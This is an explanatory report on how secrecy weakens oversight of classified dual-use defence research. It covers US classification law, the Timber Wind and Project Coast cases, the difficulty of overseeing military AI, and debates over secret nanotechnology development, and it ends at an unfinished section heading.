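# Oversight of Dual-Use Research in Classified Defence-Industry Partnerships

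## How defence research becomes secret and who can still see it

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, whether civilian or military. For example, a method for drying a vaccine into a powder that patients can inhale could also help someone spread a toxin through the air. Governments pay companies and laboratories to do a good deal of this research, and when officials think an enemy could benefit from the results, they keep them secret. They usually do this by classifying the results, which means the state restricts their release by law because disclosure could damage national security.

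Defence ministries have bought technology in this way for decades, from nuclear rockets and biological defences to the AI models that companies now run on classified networks. Secrecy keeps a country's weapons designs and the weak points in its defences from adversaries. It also hides hazardous work from the people who would normally examine it, such as journal referees, safety regulators and reporters. The American secrecy system is the easiest to describe because the United States publishes its rules, even where the programmes stay hidden.

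### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic American rules for classifying information. It has three levels, based on the harm an official expects from disclosure: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can classify information in the first place, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, several of which closely fit dual-use research: weapons systems, scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and installations, and weapons of mass destruction.

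The same order bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Basic research with no clear relation to national security must also stay unclassified. Officials who cannot name an earlier release date must normally set one ten years away, or up to 25 if the subject is sensitive enough. Only people who lawfully hold a classified document can use the order's process for challenging its status, so these limits depend heavily on insiders who are willing to object.

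A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. To see any particular secret, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their task requires the information. For contractors, an authorised holder of the information decides who has a need-to-know, according to *Acronyms and Definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. This matters for oversight because a toxicologist with a Top Secret clearance who worries about a programme's safety has no right to look at it unless someone who already holds the information agrees that the toxicologist's job requires it.

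Nuclear information follows a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the executive order leaves untouched. The eCFR defines the act's main category, Restricted Data, as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Restricted Data is secret from the start, and people in the field often call it "born secret", whereas information under the executive order is open until an official classifies it. The definition also does not require the government to own the data or to have paid for them. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building US nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian nuclear regulator, grant their own clearances,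 called Q and L, for this material.

### An invented project, from contract to special access

Suppose a fictional company called Larch Aerosols makes inhalable vaccine powders. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, wants to know how well its masks and air detectors would cope with a toxin in the same form. The results could protect soldiers, but they would also show an attacker where the protection fails.

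Before Larch can see anything classified, it needs a facility clearance, a government finding that the company itself is eligible for access. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the agency that wants the work or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor Larch, which cannot apply on its own. Larch must exist under US law, have its premises in the United States and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. Foreign owners must not have so much influence over it that access would be against the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. If Larch later proves unable or unwilling to protect classified information, the government can revoke the clearance, and Larch must return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

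These conditions test whether Larch can keep a secret. None of them concerns the hazards of the powder, and a company that is very good at keeping secrets can still handle toxins badly.

The contract counts as classified if Larch needs classified information to perform it, even when the contract document itself is open. A security classification specification attached to the contract, or a classification guide from an authorised official, sets out which facts are secret and at what level. Larch's chemists cannot classify anything on their own authority, but they must mark each new report according to that guidance. Secrecy can also extend to discoveries that nobody had in mind when the parties signed the contract. If a chemist gets a result that the guidance does not cover but that seems to need protection, Larch must treat it as classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has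 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

If the masks turn out to leak, DoD may decide that ordinary Secret or Top Secret handling is too loose and set up a special access program (SAP), a classified programme with a named access list and stricter controls than its classification level alone requires. Only six senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, and their principal deputies can create a SAP, unless the president authorises someone else. Unless a statute requires the programme, the official must find that the information is under exceptional threat or exceptionally vulnerable, and that the normal access rules are not enough to protect it.

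The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) allows only the Deputy Secretary to approve special access programs (SAPs) for new and novel information. Under the companion directive, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the department's General Counsel reviews the plan for legality and a central office keeps a single record of everyone with access. A Larch chemist who helped make the powder but is not in that record cannot read the test results.

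Each special access programme (SAP) in the US Department of Defense (DoD) has an oversight authority, a senior official who must keep the work within its approved scope and review every year whether it still needs SAP protection. The annual review does not assess whether the research is wise. Oversight authorities are also not always separate from the work. One of them is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, whose duties include cultivating new technology that requires SAP protection. DoD rules also allow one official to both manage and oversee a programme, provided that the official coordinates with the other oversight authorities. Security inspection is also moving closer to the programmes. By July 2029, the parts of DoD that rely on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to oversee the security of their SAP contractors must choose another office to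 do so.

The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, has a standing right to examine special access programmes from outside the Department of Defense. The head of an agency can limit that access to the office's director and one other employee or, for extraordinarily sensitive programmes, to the director alone.

SAPs also differ in how much officials may admit. DoD can confirm that an acknowledged SAP exists while keeping its details secret. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is itself classified. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as an example of a formerly unacknowledged SAP. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP whose details the Secretary of Defense withholds from the full defence committees of Congress.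 The law then requires the Secretary to give those details only to each committee's chair and ranking minority member (the senior member from the smaller party). The Federation puts the number of legislators at eight. The U.S. Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017) adds the committees' staff directors to the people informed. If the Larch project became a waived SAP, almost no one in Congress would know about it, and neither would the people who live next to the test site.

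### Laboratories that the government owns and companies run

Some secret research takes place at government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, where the state owns the land, buildings and equipment and pays the bills, while a company or university employs the scientists and runs the site under contract. The main US nuclear weapons laboratories work this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos, in New Mexico, from 1943 until 2006, when a company the university had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and other partners took over. A Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia National Laboratories in 2017.

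The Department of Energy is both buyer and supervisor in this arrangement. It owns these sites, commissions the work and sets many of the safety rules that the contractor has to follow. Other firms can join through a cooperative research and development agreement. The government laboratory contributes staff, facilities and equipment but no money, and the outside firm can contribute funds as well as people.

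### Secrecy orders on patents

If Larch had developed its powder entirely at its own expense, with no government contract, and then applied for a patent, the government could still bar it from disclosing the invention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that a private person or company made and wholly owns.

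The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) describes the procedure in a 2025 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*. If the head of an interested agency believes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The mildest type of order mainly prevents unlawful export and leaves the owner fairly free to use the technology. Another puts classified technical data under the same rules as other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed each year. If the owner petitions for release, the patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency concerned, so the owner does not get a neutral judge. The U.S. Code also allows an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Few owners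 seem to seek release, as the USPTO expects about five petitions a year to lift an order.

The number of secrecy orders in effect reached 6,543 in fiscal year 2025. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an online analysis of the law, counts 102 new orders and 30 lifted in 2025, and *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, reports that 18 fell on private inventors. Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 356 new orders and 40 lifted in fiscal 2024, which left 6,471 in effect. The office had imposed only 45 new orders in fiscal 2020. The Navy and the Air Force together requested 281 of the 356 orders in 2024. None of the 356 fell on private inventors, compared with 25 orders in fiscal 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists (2016) found that most orders cover inventions developed with government support.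 Agencies can therefore impose secrecy on purely private research, but they rarely do. An order can still seriously harm an inventor, and getting compensation may take a lawsuit. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the US Air Force over a secrecy order and settled in 2015 for $63,000.

Britain has a similar power under its Patents Act 1977. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* describes an automated system that screens every application against criteria from the Ministry of Defence and other departments. Withdrawing the application does not lift a secrecy direction, and breaching one is a crime.

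### What remains of the ordinary checks

If Larch did its toxin work openly, other scientists would review it before publication and try to repeat it afterwards. Civilian regulators would inspect the laboratory, injured workers or neighbours could sue, reporters could ask questions, and customers and investors could take their money elsewhere.

Scientific review continues in a reduced form when research is classified. Cleared researchers hold classified conferences and can criticise each other's work. In a special access programme (SAP), only people on the access list can do this, and most of them work on the programme. Safety and environmental laws still apply unless a statute makes an exception, but an inspector needs both a clearance and a need-to-know to read the records that would reveal a violation.

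People can still sue, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case on national security grounds. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes a suit over identification software in which the plaintiff accused the government of infringing a patent and copyrights. The suit failed after the government invoked the privilege. Reporters can publish leaked information, but it remains classified, so officials still cannot discuss it freely. The main customer in this market is the government that ordered the secrecy, and investors cannot price a risk that they may not know about.

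Of these checks, the courts and the press remain the most independent, but they also have the most difficulty getting the facts. The others now work largely through people to whom the government has granted access. Governments have therefore added substitutes, such as notices to legislators, review boards whose members hold clearances, inspectorates and duties to disclose. Some of these are external checks, meaning scrutiny by a body that does not run, pay for or profit from the programme, while others only appear to be external.

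To judge how much a substitute is worth, it helps to ask what triggers it, what it is allowed to examine, whether it can stop the work, and who is told the result.

A successful challenge to a classification can end a document's secrecy, but it gives no one power over the research itself. Only someone with access can begin a challenge. If the agency refuses, the objector can appeal to a panel of senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice and other executive bodies, all of whom must be eligible for access to classified information. The panel can overrule the agency, although the agency's head may then appeal to the president, and the document stays classified in the meantime. If a Larch chemist won such an appeal, the panel would have to inform the public of its decision in some suitable form, but it could not stop the tests.

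## How secrecy weakens the checks on dangerous research

Much secret research is probably careful and lawful, but when something goes wrong, fewer people are in a position to notice, and most of them depend on the programme for their work. The example of Larch Aerosols, the fictional company that tests army masks and detectors against a powdered toxin, shows how this can happen.

Suppose Larch's chemists underestimate how long the powder stays in the air and fit their test chamber with filters that are too weak. In a special access programme (SAP), only people on the access list could catch the mistake, and they often share the assumptions that led to it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy makes sloppiness and groupthink easier, even among competent, well-meaning officials. Deeks thinks outsiders with other missions and ambitions help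 to correct these habits if they can see the work and have a say in it.

Money and reputation then make the project harder to stop. Larch earns its fee for as long as the tests continue, and the defence official who proposed them would have to admit a misjudgement to cancel them. Open defence projects have the same problem, but competing firms and sceptical reporters have something to gain from pointing out the flaws, which they cannot do if they don't know the contract exists.

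If the results show that the masks leak, officials have a good reason to classify them, because an attacker could exploit the weakness. The results would also embarrass whoever bought the masks. The rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment gives little protection here, because officials can cite the security risk whichever motive they have, and only insiders see enough to judge which one prevailed.

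Secrecy also affects people abroad. A foreign intelligence service might learn that Larch has bought equipment for handling toxins and that its scientists have stopped publishing. Either mask tests or work on a weapon would explain this. Cautious planners prepare for the weapon, perhaps by starting their own secret programme, which then alarms the first country. Dual-use research is especially prone to this spiral because defensive and offensive work can look identical from outside.

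### The Timber Wind nuclear rocket

In 1987 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the part of the Department of Defense (DoD) that researched defences against ballistic missiles, began to develop a nuclear engine for a rocket that would intercept them. It ran the work as a special access program (SAP) named Timber Wind and budgeted about $139 million for it between fiscal years 1987 and 1991. *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992), an audit by the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, describes how the work became secret and stayed that way.

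Each of the reactor's 37 fuel elements would hold millions of coated grains of uranium fuel, each less than half a millimetre across. Hydrogen would flow between the hot grains and leave the back of the engine as exhaust. Because tiny grains have a large surface area for their weight, the hydrogen could carry off heat very quickly, which could make the engine light and give it high thrust. Grumman Aerospace led the design, Babcock and Wilcox made the fuel, and Sandia National Laboratories ran the tests.

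Only about 100 people knew that the project was starting. Twelve of them worked for the Department of Energy, and none worked for NASA, which had helped run an earlier nuclear rocket programme. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization replied that key NASA staff had attended the major reviews from very early on. By February 1991 the access list had grown to about 1,500 names, according to a letter from Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. Even so, the auditors concluded that the secrecy had limited discussion of the engine's feasibility, safety, cost and other uses.

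The schedule shows why that discussion might have helped. SDIO's director expected a flight-tested interceptor with the new engine within three to five years, while experts in the field estimated that the technology needed 17 years to mature. Secrecy kept sceptics outside the programme from pressing the point while the money was being spent. It cannot explain the original misjudgement, since studies already showed that the work would take longer. Insiders also corrected part of the error within a year by putting back the flight test by at least two years.

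SDIO's director justified special access as a way to hide the link between the engine and missile defence, keep the Soviet Union from copying or countering it, and gain a lead in time. The auditors found all three reasons weak. SDIO's mission was public, the open literature on nuclear rockets went back decades, and the Department of Energy had commissioned an unclassified study of this type of reactor for missile defence. DoD's rules also required a written explanation of why ordinary protection would not be enough. The obvious alternative was Restricted Data, the separate legal category for nuclear information, which SDIO had used for its X-ray laser. Officials told the auditors that managers had examined the question closely, but when the auditors asked for the documents, they learned that none existed.

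Another motive that came up in interviews involved the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. According to the audit, a DoD security official said that some colleagues had worried that the Soviets might see Timber Wind as a violation, because the technology might also lead to an anti-satellite weapon, and that this worry had helped to justify the secrecy. The auditors called this an invalid reason, since officials may not classify information to conceal violations of the law. SDIO objected strongly, replying that the treaty had never covered anti-satellite weapons, that its compliance staff had found the project lawful, and that the official now denied that the worry had helped to justify anything. The auditors kept the passage but added that the discussion had concerned Soviet perceptions, not any actual illegal act. The treaty clearly came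 up when officials approved the secrecy, but how much it influenced them remains in dispute.

The evidence that secrecy was used to prevent embarrassment is firmer, and it comes from the end of the programme. Someone with access gave information to Aftergood, who was not cleared to have it, and newspapers reported on the rocket in April 1991. That October SDIO handed the work to the Air Force, which announced it in January 1992 under a new name without acknowledging any connection to Timber Wind. Air Force officials told the auditors that, because of the leak, they did not want their programme associated with Timber Wind. The auditors judged that hiding the connection broke the rule against classifying information to prevent embarrassment. In its written comments, the Air Force denied ever asking for the connection to be classified.

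The auditors rejected or could not confirm much of what Aftergood had alleged:

- They found adequate controls over testing and no evidence of illegal or improper tests. The Department of Energy had to approve each nuclear test in advance. When one experiment on the fuel produced unexplained anomalies, the department let testing continue but ordered a review.
- Aftergood feared that DoD planned to fly a reactor inside the atmosphere. The auditors found only preliminary plans for a test in Earth orbit, which the budget could not have paid for.
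- They did not substantiate the claim that DoD had failed to keep Congress informed, and they listed hearings going back to March 1988. The only one they listed before the House Armed Services Committee, however, took place about two weeks after the newspaper reports.
- They thought the programme was over-classified, but they did not find that DoD had originally meant to avoid controversy or technical competition.

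The auditors also dropped a draft finding that DoD might have violated the Atomic Energy Act by starting work that belonged to the Department of Energy. SDIO's lawyer had argued that the act restricts the making of nuclear weapons and reactors but leaves DoD free to do research. The auditors accepted that they had relied on the wrong part of the act, because Timber Wind was only a technology demonstration.

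According to the lawyer's reply, officials prepared a classified environmental assessment for a planned test reactor in Nevada. The assessment led to recommendations for substantial design changes before the reactor ran at significant power. A secret review could therefore find problems, but SDIO authorised construction anyway after the Department of Energy certified that the facility would be usable without the changes. Construction had still not begun in 1992, because the Air Force had decided that it needed an unclassified assessment first.

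Timber Wind's sponsors remained interested after the secrecy ended. The contractors kept working under their SDIO contracts with no change in scope, and the Air Force estimated the research would cost about $800 million in all. But by then other agencies could openly decline to join. The auditors reported that neither NASA nor the Department of Energy was budgeting for the engine, although the Air Force believed both were.

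### Project Coast

A separate department monitored Timber Wind's tests, but there was almost no oversight of Project Coast, the chemical and biological weapons programme that South Africa's military ran in the 1980s and early 1990s. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which examined human rights abuses under apartheid, drew on public hearings in 1998 and documents that investigators had seized in 1997 for its *Special Investigation into Project Coast*.

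The South African military said that it needed its chemical and biological warfare programme for defence. According to Gould and Folb (2000), in *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, South African troops in Angola had captured Cuban vehicles fitted with air filters and carrying gas masks and nerve gas antidotes, and commanders concluded that the Cubans meant to use chemical weapons. Soldiers who feared a chemical attack themselves would have had just as much reason to carry this equipment. In 1981 the military sent Wouter Basson, a young army doctor, abroad to study Western programmes. He reported that other countries used civilian front companies for offensive research. South Africa organised its programme on that basis, although Western armed forces actually developed chemical weapons within their own structures. In practice, the military gave as much weight to finding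 new agents for controlling crowds at home as it did to the Cuban threat.

The front companies looked like private businesses but depended on military contracts. They could recruit scientists at salaries the army could not offer and buy materials without revealing the customer. A committee of senior officers supervised them. Basson was its secretary and its only direct link to the companies. Once the companies were running, the committee met about once a year to approve the budget. Daniel Knobel, the military's surgeon general and the project's manager, said the members lacked the scientific background to follow the details. They also did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with.

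Inside the laboratories, need-to-know rules kept scientists from learning what their colleagues were working on and often what became of their own results. Gould and Folb point out that this made each scientist less likely to realise that the programme had gone beyond what they considered acceptable. Some did see ethical problems and stayed because they needed the jobs. Others supported the government and thought the country was at war. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that managers had also threatened staff who stepped out of line, sometimes with death.

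One laboratory made poisons to kill individuals, and its head of research drew up a list of items supplied to operatives. Knobel conceded that such a list could not belong to a legitimate defensive programme. Another company made roughly a tonne of ecstasy, supposedly for crowd control, but no witness could describe tests showing that the drug would work. The commission called the research "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive". It found that the commanders had been grossly negligent in funding work they made no effort to understand, and that the programme had allowed individuals to enrich themselves.

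Secrecy also covered breaches of international law. In 1975, South Africa ratified the treaty banning biological weapons, but years later it built a laboratory to produce disease-causing organisms. In January 1993, the month countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, Knobel advised the defence minister to conceal a new type of tear gas from the convention and continue developing it covertly.

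Outsiders noticed signs that something was wrong. The Mail & Guardian reports that activists from the environmental group Earthlife Africa became suspicious in early 1992, when they found that one of the companies had polluted a stormwater drain. By the end of 1993 the American and British governments had raised concerns with South Africa, but the South African public still knew very little about the programme. Neither the activists nor the foreign diplomats could examine it. A full public account came only after the government that created the programme had lost power.

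Even then, the commission could not determine exactly who was responsible. It found that overall understanding and direction of the programme had rested with Basson, but no one at its hearings would accept direct responsibility. A judge acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002. Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) reports that the judge found the prosecution had not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A medical disciplinary panel found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, but a court later ordered its members to step aside. Venter's *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson’s request to halt disciplinary proceedings* reports that the High Court refused to end the case in 2026, more than 40 years after some of the events. Basson maintains that he was a soldier following orders.

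### Why some secrets are worth keeping

Governments still have reason to keep some research secret. An agency can release a secret later, but it cannot take back a recipe that has reached someone who wants to use it. SDIO made a similar argument to the auditors, saying that officials could not prove ordinary security was too weak without trying it, and that if it failed, the damage would already be done.

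The argument is strongest for knowledge that a small group could use. Armies need to study poisons and diseases to protect their troops. The Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee, a Canadian oversight panel, accepts in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the government must equip and train its forces against such weapons as long as the threat lasts. This research reveals where masks and vaccines fail, and that information can stay useful to an attacker for decades.

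Even the investigators of Project Coast wanted some facts to remain secret. The South African government asked the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to hold its hearing in private, partly because it feared that a public hearing would help other countries or groups build chemical and biological weapons. The commission refused, but it let a government lawyer attend to prevent dangerous disclosures. It also criticised Knobel for agreeing to the destruction of records. It thought he should have preserved them and restricted access, which would have kept them from criminals while leaving evidence for investigators.

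Secrecy can also protect a lead over a rival. DoD officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that missile defence was among the top targets of Soviet espionage. They had evidence that the Soviets were also working on nuclear rockets, and believed that American designs were ahead in some areas. A spy could assemble harmless-looking facts into a picture of the whole system. SDIO claimed that special access had won a lead of more than three years. The auditors found no evidence for this and noted that the engine was still at least a decade from maturity. But the officials fairly objected that the auditors were second-guessing a 1987 decision in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

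Protecting a lead over rivals is a weaker reason for secrecy than keeping a dangerous recipe from spreading, because the lead shrinks as rivals make their own discoveries and matters little if the technology never works. Hiding a programme can keep rivals from copying it, but if they learn only that it exists, they may imagine something worse and prepare for that. Secrecy probably prevents copying best when it is complete, because rivals then have nothing to react to.

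Many of these arguments support hiding particular facts, such as performance figures or production methods, but not the existence of a programme. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DoD, took this position on Timber Wind in January 1991 after Congress had ordered a review. It accepted that some of the technology and missions might deserve strict protection, but recommended acknowledging the programme so that people could debate its safety and health effects.

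### Secrecy or bad management?

Open programmes also waste money, miss deadlines and employ dishonest people, so it would be wrong to blame secrecy for everything that happened in these two cases. One test is whether proper management would have prevented a harm even with the secrecy in place.

Better management could have prevented some of the harms, even under secrecy. Project Coast's committee could have met every month and appointed an independent toxicologist with a clearance. South Africa had the expertise. Peter Folb, a pharmacologist at the University of Cape Town who later wrote the article with Gould, helped the commission make sense of the laboratories' documents within a few months. Timber Wind's missing justification was also a management failure. The officials responsible did not enforce a rule, in force since 1986, that required a written explanation.

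Better management would not have prevented other harms. When need-to-know rules work as intended, they separate scientists from one another and hide the purpose of their work from them. Perfect paperwork would not have let the public debate whether it was wise to launch nuclear reactors on interceptors, nor would it have reassured a foreign government that could see only fragments of the programme.

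In most of Project Coast's worst failures, secrecy and bad management reinforced each other. Fraud happens in open companies too, but here the money moved through front companies and foreign accounts, and the officers in charge could present their own ignorance as good security. Secrecy does not make managers negligent, but it lets negligence continue for longer. In the United States, a committee that examined Cold War radiation experiments on people described a similar mixture of secrecy and bad management. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reports that the committee judged the initial secrecy and the later lack of honesty to have probably done more damage than the radiation itself.

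Canada also does sensitive research on chemical and biological defence, and its experience suggests that secret research can have outside reviewers, but that someone still has to act on what they find. The Logic reports that a panel of three scientists checks that the work is defensive, professional and of minimal risk to the public. The panel's report on 2022 waited more than a year for responses from successive defence ministers before its release.

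Timber Wind and Project Coast show how checks on secret research can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The public knows about them because of a leak and a change of government, and programmes that caused no trouble are less likely to be exposed in either way.

### The double black box

With access to the files, the Timber Wind auditors could discover that a required document did not exist. Deeks argues that artificial intelligence adds a difficulty that access alone does not solve. Classification and weak oversight already make national security decisions a black box to outsiders. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because their users, and often even their programmers, cannot follow the internal process that leads to a given output. Deeks calls the use of such a system inside a secret programme a "double black box".

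One of Deeks's examples in Just Security is software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, eventually, potential targets. Suppose it wrongly flags a farmer's truck. An investigator without access will probably never hear of the mistake. Even one who can read every order and interview every operator may still not learn why the software flagged that truck. The operators may not know either, which makes it difficult to decide whether the fault lies with them, the supplier or the official who approved the system.

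Deeks has since expanded the argument into a book. Patel's (2025) review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, singles out the book's account of how this hampers people whose job is to check the government. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether an AI tool helped produce an intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Contractors can make matters worse by being careless or untruthful about their training data, or by refusing to share it.

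Testers can check drone software without understanding how it works by running it on footage where they already know the right answers and counting its mistakes. If it confuses farm trucks with military vehicles one time in ten, that is reason enough to stop using it. But testers need access to the software, realistic footage and permission to report the results to people outside the programme. In practice, secrecy may therefore do more to prevent scrutiny than the difficulty of explaining the system.

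Deeks looks to technology companies and foreign allies as checks alongside Congress and government lawyers. Patel doubts that the companies will restrain their customer, since they have promoted military AI as a national necessity and warned that regulation would hold it back. Patel also sees a practical problem with modelling oversight of AI on the rules for covert operations. Those rules are designed for separate events that officials can report to Congress one at a time. An AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously, and Congress would first have to decide which of its outputs count as events.

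## Nanotechnology: warnings about secret development and what military programmes did

Outsiders learned about Timber Wind and Project Coast only after the work was well under way. But in the 1980s, long before anyone could build the machines they feared, writers began warning about secret military programmes in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Governments have since spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but the research they have openly funded is much more modest than what those writers warned about.

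### Nanoscale materials and molecular manufacturing

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and nanotechnology usually means work on structures up to 100 nanometres across. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) gives the width of a DNA molecule as 2 nanometres. Manufacturers make such structures by carving or adding material with large machines, as chipmakers do, or by letting ingredients arrange themselves through ordinary chemistry. The results include lighter and stronger materials, smaller electronics and particles that carry drugs around the body. None of these products can build anything, though some may be toxic or have military uses.

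The early warnings concerned molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects by placing molecules one at a time under computer control. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central device, the assembler, would move molecules into position and hold them until they bonded. With the right program, it could make almost anything, including another assembler.

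The copying matters because atoms are so small. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds (2003) quotes Drexler's view that a million movements a second would be slow for an assembler's arm. At that speed, an arm that placed one carbon atom per movement would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. But if the arm first built a copy of itself, and both then built copies, 50 rounds of doubling would produce about a million billion arms, which together could build the gram in under a minute.

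By 2015 Drexler preferred the term "atomically precise manufacturing", to separate this idea from what most people now mean by nanotechnology, according to notes of a conversation with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015). Open Philanthropy's review of the field mentions that IBM researchers have arranged single atoms to spell the company's name, but moving atoms one by one is still a long way from manufacturing. Zyvex Labs, an atomic-scale fabrication company, says that a practical system needs huge numbers of arms working in parallel, and that getting them to do so would take at least as much development as the arm itself.

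### Drexler on secret and open development

Drexler expected the first country with assemblers to gain an overwhelming military advantage, because it could build weapons quickly and in vast numbers. He thought a ban would fail because chemistry leads to assemblers in small, useful steps with no obvious place to stop, and because inspectors could not find microscopic machines as they can find a reactor. He also thought that a ban in the democracies alone would let someone else take the lead.

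Drexler also opposed a secret crash programme. The work would involve too many people for too many years to stay hidden from the Soviet Union, whose analysts would fear a decisive weapon and might advise an attack while one was still possible. This is the same spiral as in the Larch example, with much more at stake. He wanted the democracies to keep their lead through institutions that were "as open as possible, consistent with their mission", perhaps with a role for the Soviets.

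That last condition allows a lot of secrecy, some of which Drexler supported. He favoured hiding the details of the first assemblers to gain time for building automated defences, which he called active shields. Foreign inspectors could examine the shields' key designs and production steps to learn what they would do, without learning how to make them. The Defense Science Board later took a similar position on Timber Wind.

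Drexler's other argument for openness was that secret committees get technical facts wrong. He cited the case of Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer who had urged NASA to launch components into low orbit on several smaller rockets and assemble the Moon vehicle there. An expert committee supported the idea, but its report ended up in a White House safe, and Drexler says no one ever answered the arguments. NASA did reach the Moon with its giant rockets, so the episode is better evidence that officials closed the debate than that they chose badly.

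Kantrowitz later proposed a procedure that Drexler called a fact forum. Each side would list its main factual claims and cross-examine the other in public. Technical experts acceptable to both sides would then write down what was known and what remained uncertain, without recommending a policy. A fact forum could not stop a project. It would also be hard to use on a classified one, because holding it in private would remove the publicity that was supposed to make people trust it.

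### Gubrud on arms races

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud doubted that one country would gain the decisive lead that Drexler expected. Research was already under way worldwide, and the cost of reaching molecular manufacturing early would rise so steeply that a determined country might get only a few years ahead. He therefore worried more about a confrontation between near equals.

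Gubrud calls an arms race unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis unstable if striking first does. He thought molecular manufacturing would make both unstable. If a manufacturing system could copy itself in 15 minutes, a country that began building weapons one hour after its rival would be four doublings behind, or outnumbered 16 to one. After a four-hour delay, it would be outnumbered by more than 65,000 to one, provided neither side ran out of materials. Crises would become more dangerous because tiny weapons from both sides would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, where an attack would come with almost no warning.

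These pressures would encourage secrecy. A country that knew its technology was inferior might start building early and in secret to make up the difference. If its rivals found out, it might feel compelled to use the weapons before it lost the advantage. Even countries that had built nothing would have reason to suspect one another.

Gubrud admitted that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons would be hard to verify. But he thought countries could promise not to build huge arsenals, or the factories for them, and let treaty partners monitor their territory. They would need to agree on this in peacetime, because a country in a crisis would probably pull out. But an advanced system could fill an arsenal within a day, so a clean inspection would prove little about what a country had the next day. Monitoring would work best early on, while the machines still needed special facilities and materials.

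Gubrud's conclusions depend heavily on copying speeds that no one has demonstrated, and he wrote in 1997 that no one was close to an assembler. He added that artificial intelligence capable of running whole factories could create similar dangers without assemblers, though probably more slowly.

### Locks on the factory

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded an advocacy group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted to build the controls into the machines. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) describes a "nanofactory" about the size of a microwave oven, with its molecular arms fixed inside. It would need permission from a central controller before making anything, and it would permanently disable itself if someone disconnected it. Product designers would work with blocks 1,000 atoms wide, which are small enough for designing a tiny motor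 or computer but too large for designing another nanofactory.

Phoenix and Treder wanted these locked factories to be widely available, because they thought heavy restrictions would encourage black markets and covert projects. They expected that the second project to develop the technology would be easier and more dangerous than the first.

The plan would work better for consumers than for armies, because a defence ministry that wants weapons or spying devices would still want an unlocked factory, even if its citizens had locked ones. Whoever ran the central controller would also decide what everyone else could make. That fits badly with another of the group's aims, since Treder says that responsible development includes preventing any nation, bloc or company from gaining a monopoly.

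The group later published a fictional scenario about a secret programme, which appears in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007). In the story, a US president orders secret work on molecular manufacturing after a terrorist attack. The work succeeds, and the government uses the technology to hide millions of surveillance devices in consumer goods. The CIA finds no evidence of a rival Chinese project until China uses its results to disarm North Korea. Congress investigates the American programme only after amateur hackers find the devices. The story illustrates an easily overlooked harm of secrecy, though it is not evidence about real programmes. The president holds back uses that would reveal the technology, so the public never gets the cheap solar power it could have provided.

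The essay *Corporate Cornucopia* argues that a company is more likely than a government to develop advanced nanotechnology first, because most important recent technologies came from business, while large government research efforts have often failed. If a company did succeed first, the government could still impose secrecy on its patent applications.

### Altmann's criteria for preventive arms control

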